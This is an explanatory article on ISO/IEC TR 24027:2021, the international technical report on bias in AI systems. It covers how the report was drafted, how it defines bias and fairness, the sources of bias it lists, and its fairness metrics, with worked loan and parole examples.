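# ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021, the international technical report on bias in AI systems

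## What the report is and how it was made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* on 5 November 2021. It is a technical report on bias in artificial intelligence, meaning systematic differences in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Most people refer to it by its number, ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021, or TR 24027 for short. It is 39 pages long, and ISO/IEC sell it for 181 Swiss francs. It covers an AI system's whole life cycle, from data collection and training through testing to everyday use, with particular attention to systems that help people make decisions. Its examples include loan applications, hiring, parole and face recognition.

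### Who writes such documents

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, among them BSI in the United Kingdom, DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. A national body interested in a subject has the right to sit on the committee that handles it. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which assigned artificial intelligence to its subcommittee SC 42. The subcommittee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020) lists 31 participating countries, which vote. They include the United States, China and much of Europe, as well as Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Another 16 countries had observer status. Organisations such as the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation take part through liaison agreements.

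Working groups of experts, a level further down, do the drafting. Working group 3 (WG 3) deals with trustworthiness, which covers robustness, risk management, explainability and ethics as well as bias. Ireland holds its chair (the "convenor") and its secretariat, according to the National Standards Authority of Ireland's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Structure*. Much of the work happens on video calls. In *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, the convenor, Filip (2024), counted 41 of them in the six months between two plenary meetings. Each document has a project editor, who keeps the draft and makes the changes the group agrees on.

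### What force the report has

Nobody can obtain a certificate of conformity with TR 24027. The reason lies in the type of document.

A technical report such as TR 24027 informs its readers and sets no requirements. An international standard can set requirements, and an auditor can check an organisation against them. A technical specification can also set requirements, but it has not reached the status of a full international standard. TR 24027's successor on the same subject, TS 12791, is a technical specification. ISO/IEC published it in 2024 under the title *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*.

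Under EU law, a harmonised standard is one that the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write and then references in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows the standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". A company may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to show compliance another way. The draft standard prEN 18283, on managing bias, is meant to become a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, whereas following TR 24027 gives no presumption of conformity.

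As a technical report, TR 24027 sets no requirements, and its wording reflects this. ISO's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements, and the word appears only in the foreword, where ISO disclaims responsibility for identifying patent rights. The body usually uses "can" instead. For example, ISO/IEC write that "fairness objectives can be made explicit" before testing. A developer who sets no fairness objectives has not departed from that sentence, so an auditor could not cite it as grounds for finding them non-compliant.

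A customer could still copy some of the advice into a contract with a supplier, and the contract would then create the duty to follow it. TR 24027 suggests adding bias-related terms to commercial agreements. WG 3 knew the limits of documents like this one, and Filip's 2024 list of the group's key issues included the need for "verifiable requirements standards" that regulators could use.

### Drafting, 2018 to 2021

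At its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, SC 42 set up a study group on trustworthiness. One of the group's tasks was to look into sources of bias "in AI systems and AI aided decision making", a phrase that also appears in the report's title. At its second plenary, in California in October 2018, SC 42 formed WG 3 and gave it the study group's unfinished tasks. David Filip of Ireland, who had led the study group, became its convenor.

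By January 2019 the bias project had a number and an editor, Jutta Williams of the United States. *Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck by SC 42's chair for a United Nations telecommunications workshop (Diab, 2019), lists the project as an "editor draft", the same status as two sister reports, one an overview of trustworthiness and the other on the robustness of neural networks. Williams soon stepped down to take up other responsibilities. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom was appointed as the new editor on 12 April 2019, during the Dublin plenary. *Adam Leon Smith*, a short biography from ForHumanity, describes him as a systems verification specialist. He remained editor until the report was published, and WG 3 still listed him as its editor in 2024.

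The bias report took another two and a half years to publish. The overview of trustworthiness came out well before it, in May 2020. By then the pandemic had moved SC 42's plenaries online. The ISO/IEC catalogue entry for the bias report gives a single stage date, 5 November 2021, when the project reached stage 60.60, the code for a published document.

The bibliography gives a rougher chronology, because the drafters noted when they consulted many of their web sources. The earliest date is 6 May 2019, less than a month after Smith took over. A few more are from October 2019 and from February and April 2020, and the largest batch is from September and October 2020. At least one reference is a 2021 conference paper. The drafters therefore probably had most of the text written by the end of 2020 and spent the last year on comments and revisions.

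Some of those revisions left gaps in the numbering and incorrect cross-references, though none of these affect the substance. The definitions jump from 3.2.2 to 3.2.4 and from 3.2.8 to 3.2.10, presumably because the group deleted two entries. Clause 8 refers readers to Annex A for software tools, which are in Annex B, and to Annex B for risk management, which is in Annex C. Perhaps the worked examples now in Annex A were added late and pushed the other annexes back.

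ISO documents do not list authors. The foreword credits SC 42 as a whole, so the only people named on record are the convenor and the two editors.

The report appeared before some of the vocabulary it depends on was final. Its definitions section adopts the terms in two other SC 42 standards, ISO/IEC 22989 on AI concepts and terminology and ISO/IEC 23053 on machine-learning systems. Footnotes in the report show that both were still drafts in November 2021. They were published in 2022. TR 24027 cites them without a date, which by the usual convention means the latest edition applies, so the final definitions took effect without any change to the report.

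### Adoptions since 2021

A national or regional standards body can adopt an ISO document as its own. An "identical" adoption keeps the technical content and changes the cover, the number and sometimes the foreword. BSI (2022) adopted the report this way for the United Kingdom in October 2022.

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, adopted the report through their joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21. DIN's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, the German project page, dates the start of the work to 7 July 2023, and CEN/CENELEC (2023) published the result on 20 December of that year as CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023. Although the document is now a European one and JTC 21 also writes standards for the AI Act, it remains a technical report and creates no presumption of conformity.

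Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) released an identical adoption for comment in September 2025, labelled "Draft Indian Standard". Singapore Standards (2026) adopted the text as a "Technical Reference", also abbreviated TR. Singapore's committee for biomedical and health standards is responsible for it, although the report's worked examples are about loans.

There is no sign of a second edition. WG 3's October 2024 project list shows TR 24027 as published and includes no active project to revise it, although the group was already rewriting a quality model for AI systems that it had published only in 2023. India and Singapore have since worked from the 2021 text.

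### Some machine-learning vocabulary

Much of the report concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a procedure from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The report also briefly covers rule-based systems. Suppose a bank wants software to assess loan applications. It collects records of past loans as *training data*. Each record contains *features*, the inputs the system may use, such as income or years in the current job. It also has a *label*, the answer the system should learn to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. Training produces a *model*, which uses a new applicant's features to predict whether they will repay.

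A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into categories, here "acceptable risk" and "not acceptable". Many classifiers first compute a score, such as an estimated 75% chance that the applicant will repay, and then compare it with a *decision threshold* to get an answer. With a threshold of 80%, the bank refuses this applicant, but it would grant the loan if it lowered the threshold to 70% and kept the same model. People often choose the threshold by hand, and ISO/IEC warn that an old threshold can become invalid once the model updates on new data.

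### How the report is built

After the definitions, Clause 5 introduces bias and fairness in general terms. Clause 6 lists sources of unwanted bias over about eight pages, under three headings: human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Smith (2023) stated in a set of slides, *Operationalising AI bias standards*, that the report defines 23 types of bias. The definitions section has formal entries for only five (automation, confirmation, human cognitive, data and statistical bias), so the others have to come from the descriptions in Clause 6. That clause has 24 headings at the relevant level, but some of them, such as "Simpson's paradox" and "Distributed training", are not names of biases, so the total depends on how one counts.

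Clause 7, on metrics, is short. It fits the formulas for comparing groups into about three pages.

Clause 8, the longest at ten pages, covers what to do about unwanted bias at each stage of a system's life. At the start of a project, the drafters advise developers to work out which laws apply, whom the system will affect, where the data come from and what level of performance is acceptable. They stress consultation, because one team member from an affected group usually cannot represent the whole group.

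During design, the obvious remedy is to delete sensitive features such as gender or ethnicity. The drafters explain why this often fails. Other features act as proxies, so that a title like "Mr" or "Ms" reveals gender, and a postcode can reveal a good deal about race and income. They then sort the technical remedies by the point at which a developer intervenes:

- in the data, for example by giving more weight to a group with few records;
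- in the training process, for example by adding a penalty when results differ between groups;
- after training, for example by setting a separate decision threshold for each group.

Clause 8 recommends testing accuracy separately for each group, since a good overall figure can hide poor results for a minority. It also suggests restoring, for the test only, the demographic data that the developer removed from the inputs, because without those data nobody can check whether other inputs are still acting as proxies for them. After release, it advises continued monitoring and publishing documentation such as "model cards", short sheets that describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups.

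The report is a broad catalogue and gives little help in choosing a remedy. For example, the passage on training data describes four statistical methods for finding which features matter most to a model, then adds a note that they are "not always directly applicable" to finding bias in data.

Three annexes follow. Annex A works through numerical examples of two imaginary loan systems. Annex B lists ten open-source tools, including AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which measure bias and try to reduce it. Annex C connects the advice to ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility, and shows how a broad aim becomes tasks for particular people. For transparency, the organisation's governing body calls for procedures, management creates a template, and the project team fills it in. Annex C also lists ways for a project team to deal with unfairness, including ethics training, referral to the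 ethics board and terminating the project.

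## What the report means by bias and where it says bias comes from

### Bias, unwanted bias and fairness

ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 uses "bias" neutrally to mean any systematic difference in treatment, although most people use "biased" as a criticism. Treatment covers any kind of action, including perception, representation, prediction and decision. A program that sorts galaxies for astrophysicists is biased in this sense, even though it harms nobody.

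The report's definitions do not include *unwanted bias*, but its introduction explains the term in passing as bias that is not an intended part of the system's objectives. For example, a bank intends to treat likely defaulters differently from other loan applicants, but presumably does not intend to treat immigrants differently.

*Statistical bias* is a consistent numerical offset between an estimate and the true value, as when a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg too heavy. The scale adds 2 kg for everybody, so there is no difference in treatment and, under the report's main definition, no bias. The report still lists statistical bias as a kind of data bias, so an error can count as data bias without meeting the main definition of bias.

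The drafters decline to define *fairness*, because ideas of it vary between cultures, generations and political opinions. Two pages earlier, however, they describe it as treatment, behaviour or an outcome that "respects established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, take this as the report's concept of fairness. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a handbook for European equality bodies, objects that it leaves open which discrimination is unjust. The drafters' list of unfair effects is more concrete:

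- withholding opportunities or resources from some people;
- working less well for some people than for others;
- reinforcing stereotypes;
- demeaning people;
- showing a group too often, too rarely or not at all.

ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 uses "bias" to describe a system's inputs and components and "fairness" to describe its effects on society, but it does not apply this distinction consistently. Its definition of bias includes decisions, and its clause on metrics calls a system "sufficiently fair (or 'unbiased')" if its results for different groups are close enough.

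### Three test cases

A university favours applicants with relevant qualifications, so qualified people make up a far larger share of its hires than of the general population. ISO/IEC TR 24027 calls this biased but fair, as long as the choice of relevant qualifications does not discriminate against a demographic group. If the university required a degree that few people from poor regions could afford, it would still favour qualified applicants, but the policy would no longer look fair.

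A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased because it treats everyone alike, but qualified candidates would find it unfair. The 2023 paper *Algorithmic neutrality* argues more generally that neutrality in an algorithm is in itself neither fair nor unfair.

The third case is a self-driving car that systematically mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants. The report considers this neutral as long as the car avoids both equally. It calls the error a statistical bias, which fits its own definition poorly because a wrong category is not a numerical offset. The error would also stop being neutral if the car used hydrants to work out where it may legally park.

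### Can a classifier work without bias?

ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 states that classification and clustering algorithms "cannot function without bias". (Clustering algorithms sort cases into groups that nobody has labelled in advance.) The report argues that an algorithm required to treat all subgroups equally would have to give every case the same label.

Whether this follows depends on what a subgroup is. If the subgroups are the categories the algorithm has to tell apart, such as people who will repay a loan and people who will not, the claim is true almost by definition. Barr and colleagues restate it in this form when they say that no model can separate future reoffenders from other offenders unless it is allowed to distinguish between offenders systematically.

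If the subgroups are social groups, the claim is false. For example, if 100 immigrants and 100 non-immigrants apply for loans and 80 people in each group will repay, a perfect classifier accepts those 80 and rejects the other 20 in each group. It distinguishes between people without treating either group worse. One of the report's own loan examples is a much less accurate model that rejects 30% of each group, and it also gives people different labels.

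ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 shifts from one meaning of bias to the other. It discusses ethnicity and gender shortly before the argument and gives examples of hiring by gender immediately after it. A lender accused of turning away immigrants could quote the passage and reply that all classifiers are biased.

A better argument for a similar conclusion, which the drafters do not cite, comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. He pointed out in 1980 that a learning program needs built-in assumptions to get from past examples to new cases. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) cites this work, calls a useful leaning of this kind "positive-tendency bias", and compares it to a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses such a die cheats the other players, but a class can use the same die without wronging anyone if the teacher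 rewards sixes and allows any method of getting them. Neither Mitchell's argument nor the die comparison implies that a system has to favour one social group over another.

### Who decides what is unwanted?

If the objectives are the standard for judging bias, whoever writes them decides which biases are unwanted. Mittelstadt reads "unwanted bias" as bias that the system's provider or deployer does not want.

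The report's example of a résumé filter shows the difficulty of defining unwanted bias by intent. The filter favours years of continuous service, which disadvantages people who took time off to care for someone. The report clearly treats this as a problem. But if the employer makes continuous service an explicit objective, the bias is intended and so, by the letter of the definition, no longer unwanted, although the carers are no better off. Critics could reply that the employer intended to reward continuity, not to exclude carers. Whether the bias counts as unwanted then depends on how finely one describes the employer's intentions, which is a poor basis for an audit.

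A bias that serves a system's objectives can also be illegal. ISO/IEC give a hiring system that favours an underrepresented gender as an example of bias with a positive effect. Barr and colleagues explain that US law would class using gender in a model as "disparate treatment", while ignoring gender could lead to "disparate impact", where a neutral rule harms one group more than another.

The advice to consult the law and the people affected reduces the problem, but the definition does not require anyone to follow it. Other definitions make wrongness part of what bias means. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) quotes Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called computer systems biased if they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) discusses the philosopher Kelly, who defines bias in the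 pejorative sense as a systematic departure "from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". Under these definitions, a company cannot make a biased system unbiased by rewriting its objectives. But people first have to agree on what is unfair or which norm is genuine, and an international committee probably had good reason to avoid that debate.

The report at least defines bias. In a review cited by *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), Ghosh and Wilson found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models had no working definition. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) still found several meanings in use and no common framework.

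### Three families of sources

In ISO/IEC TR 24027's diagram of the three families of bias, arrows run from human cognitive bias to data bias and to engineering decisions, because people choose the data and design the system.

Language models can reproduce bias from people's writing, which reflects the stereotypes of their society. When a developer uses this writing to train a word-embedding model, the model represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so the stereotypes affect which words get similar numbers. If another developer uses those numbers as features in a second model, that engineering decision passes the bias on. Bias can also begin with something other than a person, such as a faulty sensor that distorts the training data.

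The table shows the main entries, with examples adapted from the report.

| Family | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking | Automation bias | A clinician trusts the software over correct information from elsewhere |
| | Confirmation bias | A developer keeps training models until one confirms a prior belief |
| | In-group bias | Only the developer's friends and colleagues test the product |
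| | Societal bias | Prejudice that many people share shapes historical records |
| | Requirements bias | Well-off developers assume that all users have good hardware |
| Data | Selection | A survey of comedy viewers trains a model of who enjoys dramas |
| | Labels | "Old" and "young" reduce a continuous range to two boxes |
| | Missing features | Patients with fragmented care have incomplete histories |
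| | Aggregation | A developer pools groups with different statistical patterns |
| | Simpson's paradox | A trend within each group reverses in the combined data |
| Engineering | Features | Most people of one gender fall into the "tall" category |
| | Algorithm | A developer uses a linear model for a non-linear problem |
| | Thresholds | An old cut-off stays in place after the model changes |
| | Model expressiveness | A model ignores past events that matter more for one group |

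In a hypothetical example of Simpson's paradox, 80 men and 20 women apply to a less selective university programme, which admits 48 of the men (60%) and 13 of the women (65%). A more selective programme gets 20 men and 80 women, and admits 4 of the men (20%) and 20 of the women (25%). Women do better in both programmes, but overall the university admits 52% of the men and only 33% of the women. A model trained on the combined figures could learn that being a woman lowers an applicant's chances. Barr and colleagues describe a milder real case at Berkeley, which admitted 44.3% of male and 34.6% of female applicants. There were no significant differences within individual programmes. The overall gap arose because women had tended to apply to the more selective ones.

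Expressiveness is the range of patterns a model can represent. If one group of borrowers has steady incomes and another does seasonal work, a model that uses only the current month's data may predict repayment well for the first group but poorly for the second, whose ability to repay becomes clear only over a whole year.

### Predicting crime from arrests

A parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release, but the available records show only former prisoners' later arrests and convictions. ISO/IEC warn that if the police arrest one group too often, a model trained on these records will overestimate that group's risk.

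They give no figures, so suppose there are two groups of 1,000 former prisoners, and 300 people in each commit another crime. The police watch the first group more closely and catch 60% of its reoffenders, compared with 30% in the second group. The records then show 180 reoffenders in the first group and 90 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first group as twice as risky, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

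An ordinary accuracy test will probably miss this, because the test data also consist of arrests. Collecting more arrest records will not help either, because they will be skewed in the same way. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that often misses women's smiles, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that learned from human ratings of job candidates and scores women too low. He also collects more data on women, but his model does not improve, because the new ratings are as slanted as the old ones.

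The records also can't show whether the prisoners who stayed in prison would have reoffended, so the model learns only from people whom earlier boards released. Its predictions can also affect later records. Barr and colleagues point out that an inflated risk estimate can lead to more surveillance of a group and then to more reconvictions.

The same problem affects healthcare. Barr and colleagues cite a study by Obermeyer and others of a US algorithm that used the cost of care as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so at the same risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients.

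### Proxies that survive deletion

A small example shows how much bias can survive through proxies after a developer deletes gender from the inputs.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied to a company in the past, and its recruiters accepted 40% of the men and 20% of the women, whatever their occupation. Occupation A had 90 female and 10 male applicants, and occupation B had 10 female and 90 male applicants. The recruiters therefore accepted 22 people from A (18 women and 4 men) and 38 from B (2 women and 36 men).

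A developer now deletes gender from the data and trains a model on occupation alone. The model gives everyone from occupation A a score of 22% and everyone from occupation B a score of 38%. The average score is 23.6% for women and 36.4% for men. The original gap of 20 percentage points has shrunk to about 13, but it persists even though the model had no data on gender and occupation had no effect on the recruiters' decisions.

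Additional proxies can widen the gap again. ISO/IEC TR 24027 lists shopping patterns as a proxy for gender, musical taste for age, and university for race. Deleting all of them is rarely practical, since a university degree may also be relevant to the job. The report describes a more targeted remedy, in which a second model predicts people's group from the first model's output, and training adjusts the first model to make that prediction harder.

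The report covers proxies in one sentence of its list of sources of bias, under "Non-representative sampling". That is an odd place for them, because occupation would reveal gender even if the 200 applicants in this example perfectly represented the company's applicants.

### How 60/40 can become 80/20

The report also gives an example of a model that makes an imbalance worse. The dataset is 60% men and 40% women, but the model's output is 80% men and 20% women. The report attributes this to maximum likelihood estimation, a standard method that chooses the model settings under which the observed data are most probable, combined with thresholds that ignore the original imbalance. It cites no study for the figures and does not show how they were derived.

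For example, a model might have to label 100 photographs, 60 of men and 40 of women. It recognises 20 of the women easily but cannot distinguish between the other 80 photographs, which show 60 men and 20 women, so it correctly estimates a 75% chance that each one shows a man. With a threshold of 50%, it labels all 80 as men. Men then make up 80% of the labels but only 60% of the photographs, and all 20 errors affect women.

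The estimates preserved the original balance, since a 75% chance of being a man across 80 people gives 60 men. The amplification came from the threshold, which turned "probably a man" into "a man". The report's explanation overstates the role of maximum likelihood in this example. Balancing the data would not solve the problem. With 50 men and 50 women, and half the women still hard to recognise, the model would label 75 people as men.

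People dispute, sometimes bitterly, whether algorithms can be biased themselves or only pass on bias from their data. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues that they can be biased themselves. The example of the photographs gives this view some support, because the decision rule adds a distortion that the data did not contain.

### Using the list as a checklist

The report lists societal bias under human thinking but adds that it "can also be considered a type of data bias", so the parole example appears under both societal bias and labels. Confirmation bias is a form of implicit bias, and implicit bias has its own heading. Confounding variables, aggregation and Simpson's paradox also have separate headings, although all three apply to the university example. The choice of programme is the confounding variable, combining the figures is the aggregation, and the reversal is the paradox.

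This overlap does little harm in a glossary, but it can cause trouble in a checklist. A company might assign the cognitive biases to its training department and the data biases to its engineers. The training department would then hold a workshop on prejudice and mark societal bias as covered, while the engineers would check that the sample is representative. Unless the engineers followed a cross-reference in the entry on labels, they might never ask what the arrest records measure.

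Suresh and Guttag organise their list by the point at which the problem enters the process, which makes it easier to choose a remedy. They distinguish six sources:

- historical bias, where accurate data reflect an undesirable state of the world;
- representation bias, where the data contain too little about some people;
- measurement bias, where a feature or label is a poor substitute for the real quantity;
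- aggregation bias, where one model has to serve groups that differ;
- evaluation bias, where the test data or metrics are unsuitable;
- deployment bias, where people use the system for something else.

The 2019 paper classes the use of arrest records to measure reoffending as measurement bias, so the obvious remedy is a better measure, not a larger sample. According to the paper, its categories can overlap in practice. A later version, used in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), adds "learning bias" for modelling choices that widen differences in performance. The ISO/IEC report cites the 2019 paper on aggregation, and its list of technical remedies closely follows the paper's wording, but it does not adopt the paper's categories. The report's list of sources of bias has no heading for deployment bias, such as using a tool that predicts reoffending to decide the length of a sentence.

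The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published another scheme four months after TR 24027. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) divides bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational. Systemic bias comes from the rules and practices of institutions and can occur even when no individual is prejudiced. Giving it a separate category avoids awkwardly classifying societal bias as cognitive. The scheme also includes feedback loops and biases that emerge during use. But its list has about fifty entries, which makes it even harder to use as a checklist than the one in TR 24027.

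The ISO/IEC scheme is weak on feedback. Barr and colleagues contrast the one-way arrows in its diagram of bias sources with the closed loop common in the research literature, where data shape the model, the model influences its users, and the users' behaviour produces new data. The report mentions that predictions can affect later predictions, but the diagram doesn't show this.

### What the list lacks for generative models

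The report came out a year before ChatGPT, and most of its examples involve a system that classifies something or makes a decision. It covers word embeddings and question answering, but has no entries for several influences on today's chatbots and image generators. The same model can portray a group differently depending on how a prompt is worded. Developers also tune chatbots using people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, which the entry on labels only partly covers. Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, and Barr and colleagues warn that this can lead to "model collapse", a decline in quality over successive rounds of training.

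*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) argues that bias follows from the nature of these models. If so, developers could not remove it by addressing separate sources one by one.

It is also harder to say what an unbiased output would be. Suresh and Guttag note that women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same proportion of women. The same question applies to image generators, and there is no objective in the prompt "make a picture of a CEO" that would settle it. The report's list of unfair effects is more useful here than its list of sources, because the effects include stereotyping and the under-representation of groups.

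## How the report measures bias

Clause 7 of ISO/IEC TR 24027 explains how to look for bias in a classifier's results. The tester runs the classifier on people for whom the correct answer is on record, such as whether they repaid a loan, and compares the results between groups using quantities the report calls "fairness metrics".

### The procedure

The method comes down to five steps:

1. Choose the characteristics on which the system should be fair, such as gender or immigration status, and split the data into groups.
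2. Choose one or more metrics and justify the choice.
3. Fix the "delta", the largest difference between groups that is still acceptable.
4. Compute each metric for each group.
5. Compare the groups. If the differences are within delta, the system counts as sufficiently fair.

The first three steps come before any testing. Otherwise, a company could look at the results and then pick a metric that its model passes. Meding (2025) calls this "fairness hacking" in *It's complicated*.

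ISO/IEC TR 24027 warns that a system can look unbiased on gender and on race and still be biased against a combination of the two. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups. It accepts 80 immigrant men, 60 immigrant women, 60 non-immigrant men and 80 non-immigrant women. The acceptance rate is 70% for both men and women, and 70% for both immigrants and non-immigrants, so neither comparison shows a gap. But the rate for immigrant women is 20 percentage points lower than the rate for immigrant men or non-immigrant women.

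### From the confusion matrix to four metrics

A confusion matrix is a table that counts a classifier's correct and incorrect decisions. In the report's loan examples, a "positive" is a creditworthy applicant, and the model predicts "positive" when it accepts someone.

| | Creditworthy | Not creditworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | True positive | False positive |
| Refused | False negative | True negative |

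The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model accepts. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of uncreditworthy applicants whom it accepts.

In the formulas below, Y is the applicant's true condition (1 for creditworthy, 0 for not), Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 for accept), and A is the applicant's group. The letters m and n stand for any two groups. For example, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=m) is the probability that the model accepts a creditworthy applicant from group m.

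- *Demographic parity*: P(Ŷ=1 | A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=n). The model accepts the same share of each group.
- *Equality of opportunity*: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=n). Creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan in each group, so the TPRs are equal.
- *Predictive equality*: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=n). Uncreditworthy people have the same chance of a loan in each group, so the FPRs are equal.
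- *Equalized odds*: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=n) for both y=0 and y=1. The TPRs are equal and so are the FPRs.

Demographic parity is the only one of the four that doesn't use the true condition. This is useful when records of that condition are unreliable, like the arrest records in the parole example. Lenders have a similar problem. A real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't fill in the bottom row of the matrix.

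A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting the right number of people from a group and still choose the wrong people. ISO/IEC TR 24027 mentions this drawback, but it also states that parity misses cases where the decision is correlated with the group. That is wrong as written, because parity tests for exactly this correlation. The intended meaning was presumably that parity misses cases where the true condition is correlated with the group.

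### Example 1: a model that passes

Annex A of the report begins with the example of a lender whose loan officers have refused 25% of immigrants' applications over the years. The lender wants to automate these decisions. It considers refusing a creditworthy applicant worse than accepting a bad risk, so it chooses demographic parity and equality of opportunity, each with a delta, or allowed difference between groups, of 2 percentage points.

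Its first model refuses 20% of immigrants and 10% of non-immigrants, and fails. The developers then remove the sensitive features, which works here although proxies often defeat it in practice. The new model gives these results:

| | Immigrants | Non-immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, accepted | 88 | 89 |
| Creditworthy, refused | 2 | 1 |
| Not creditworthy, accepted | 0 | 1 |
| Not creditworthy, refused | 10 | 9 |
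| Share refused | 12% | 10% |
| TPR | 88/90 = 97.8% | 89/90 = 98.9% |
| FPR | 0/10 = 0% | 1/10 = 10% |

The refusal rates differ by 2 points and the TPRs by about 1, so the model passes both tests. It would have failed the parity test if it had refused one more immigrant. It would have failed predictive equality and equalized odds at the same delta, because the FPRs differ by 10 points.

That 10-point gap comes from one person, a non-immigrant who got a loan despite being a bad risk. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that metrics of this kind implicitly count a positive decision as equally beneficial to people who are creditworthy and people who are not. But a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off than a refusal.

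### How much 200 applicants can show

The example probably uses groups of 100 to keep the arithmetic easy. A real lender that tested so few people could not tell whether its model met a delta of 2 points, because another 200 applicants would give somewhat different rates.

The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between the two refusal rates is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) ≈ 0.087,

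or 8.7 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10.7 points against immigrants to 6.7 points in their favour. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,900 applicants per group.

Even that would not show that the model meets the lender's delta. If the observed gap were still 2 points, the interval would run from 0 to 4 points. The lender would need a smaller observed gap as well as a larger sample. With refusal rates of 11% and 10%, for example, it would need about 7,200 applicants per group to lower the upper end of the interval to 2 points.

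The false positive rates are much less certain, because each is calculated from only ten people. Finding no errors in ten cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31%.

ISO/IEC say that testing should take place at a "statistically significant scale" but give no method. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that a fixed threshold treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They propose testing whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. They use a normal approximation, like the calculation above, only if there are at least 30 acceptances and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group. Example 1 has 12 refusals in one group and 10 in the other, so they would use a Bayesian method designed for small samples.

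Intersectional groups make the problem worse, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 30% of people overall, at least six people in a group of ten must be refused before the test detects a disadvantage. If the system refuses 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are refused.

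A company should not treat the absence of a significant gap as proof of fairness, because it could then pass by testing very few people. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) replaces pass and fail with four recommendations: reduce the bias, collect more data, monitor the system or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, its uncertainty, the number of people in the smaller group and the cost of a mistake. In the paper's simulations, choosing this way reduced the average cost of wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone. The FPR gap in Example 1 looks like a case for collecting more data.

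### Example 2: equal refusals, unequal errors

Another lender in Annex A wants to enter a new market using data that contain little information about creditworthiness. It chooses demographic parity as its only fairness metric, with a delta of 1 point. Its model passes this test because it refuses 30% of applicants in each group.

| | Immigrants | Non-immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, accepted | 65 | 65 |
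| Creditworthy, refused | 15 | 5 |
| Not creditworthy, accepted | 5 | 5 |
| Not creditworthy, refused | 15 | 25 |
| TPR | 65/80 = 81% | 65/70 = 93% |
| FPR | 5/20 = 25% | 5/30 = 17% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |

The model fails the other three tests in Clause 7. ISO/IEC TR 24027 acknowledges that using the model could be "quite controversial" and could expose the lender to accusations of discrimination.

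More of the immigrants are creditworthy, 80 compared with 70 of the non-immigrants. A perfect model would accept 80% of the immigrants and 70% of the non-immigrants, so it would fail the lender's test by a wide margin.

The lender might not notice the problem from its loan book, because accepted immigrants and non-immigrants default equally often. *Precision*, the share of accepted applicants who are creditworthy, is 65/70 in both groups. Among refused applicants, 15 of the 30 immigrants were creditworthy, compared with 5 of the 30 non-immigrants. Clause 8 recommends calculating precision for each group, but equal precision is not one of the fairness tests in Clause 7, of which this model passes one and fails three.

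### Why the metrics conflict

If p is the share of a group that is creditworthy, then

acceptance rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

For the immigrants in Example 2, this gives 0.8125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.70.

Suppose the lender now insists on equalized odds, so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. The difference between their acceptance rates is then

(TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₂).

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. If p differs between the groups, the only solution is TPR = FPR, which means the model accepts good and bad risks at the same rate and is no better than random selection at telling them apart.

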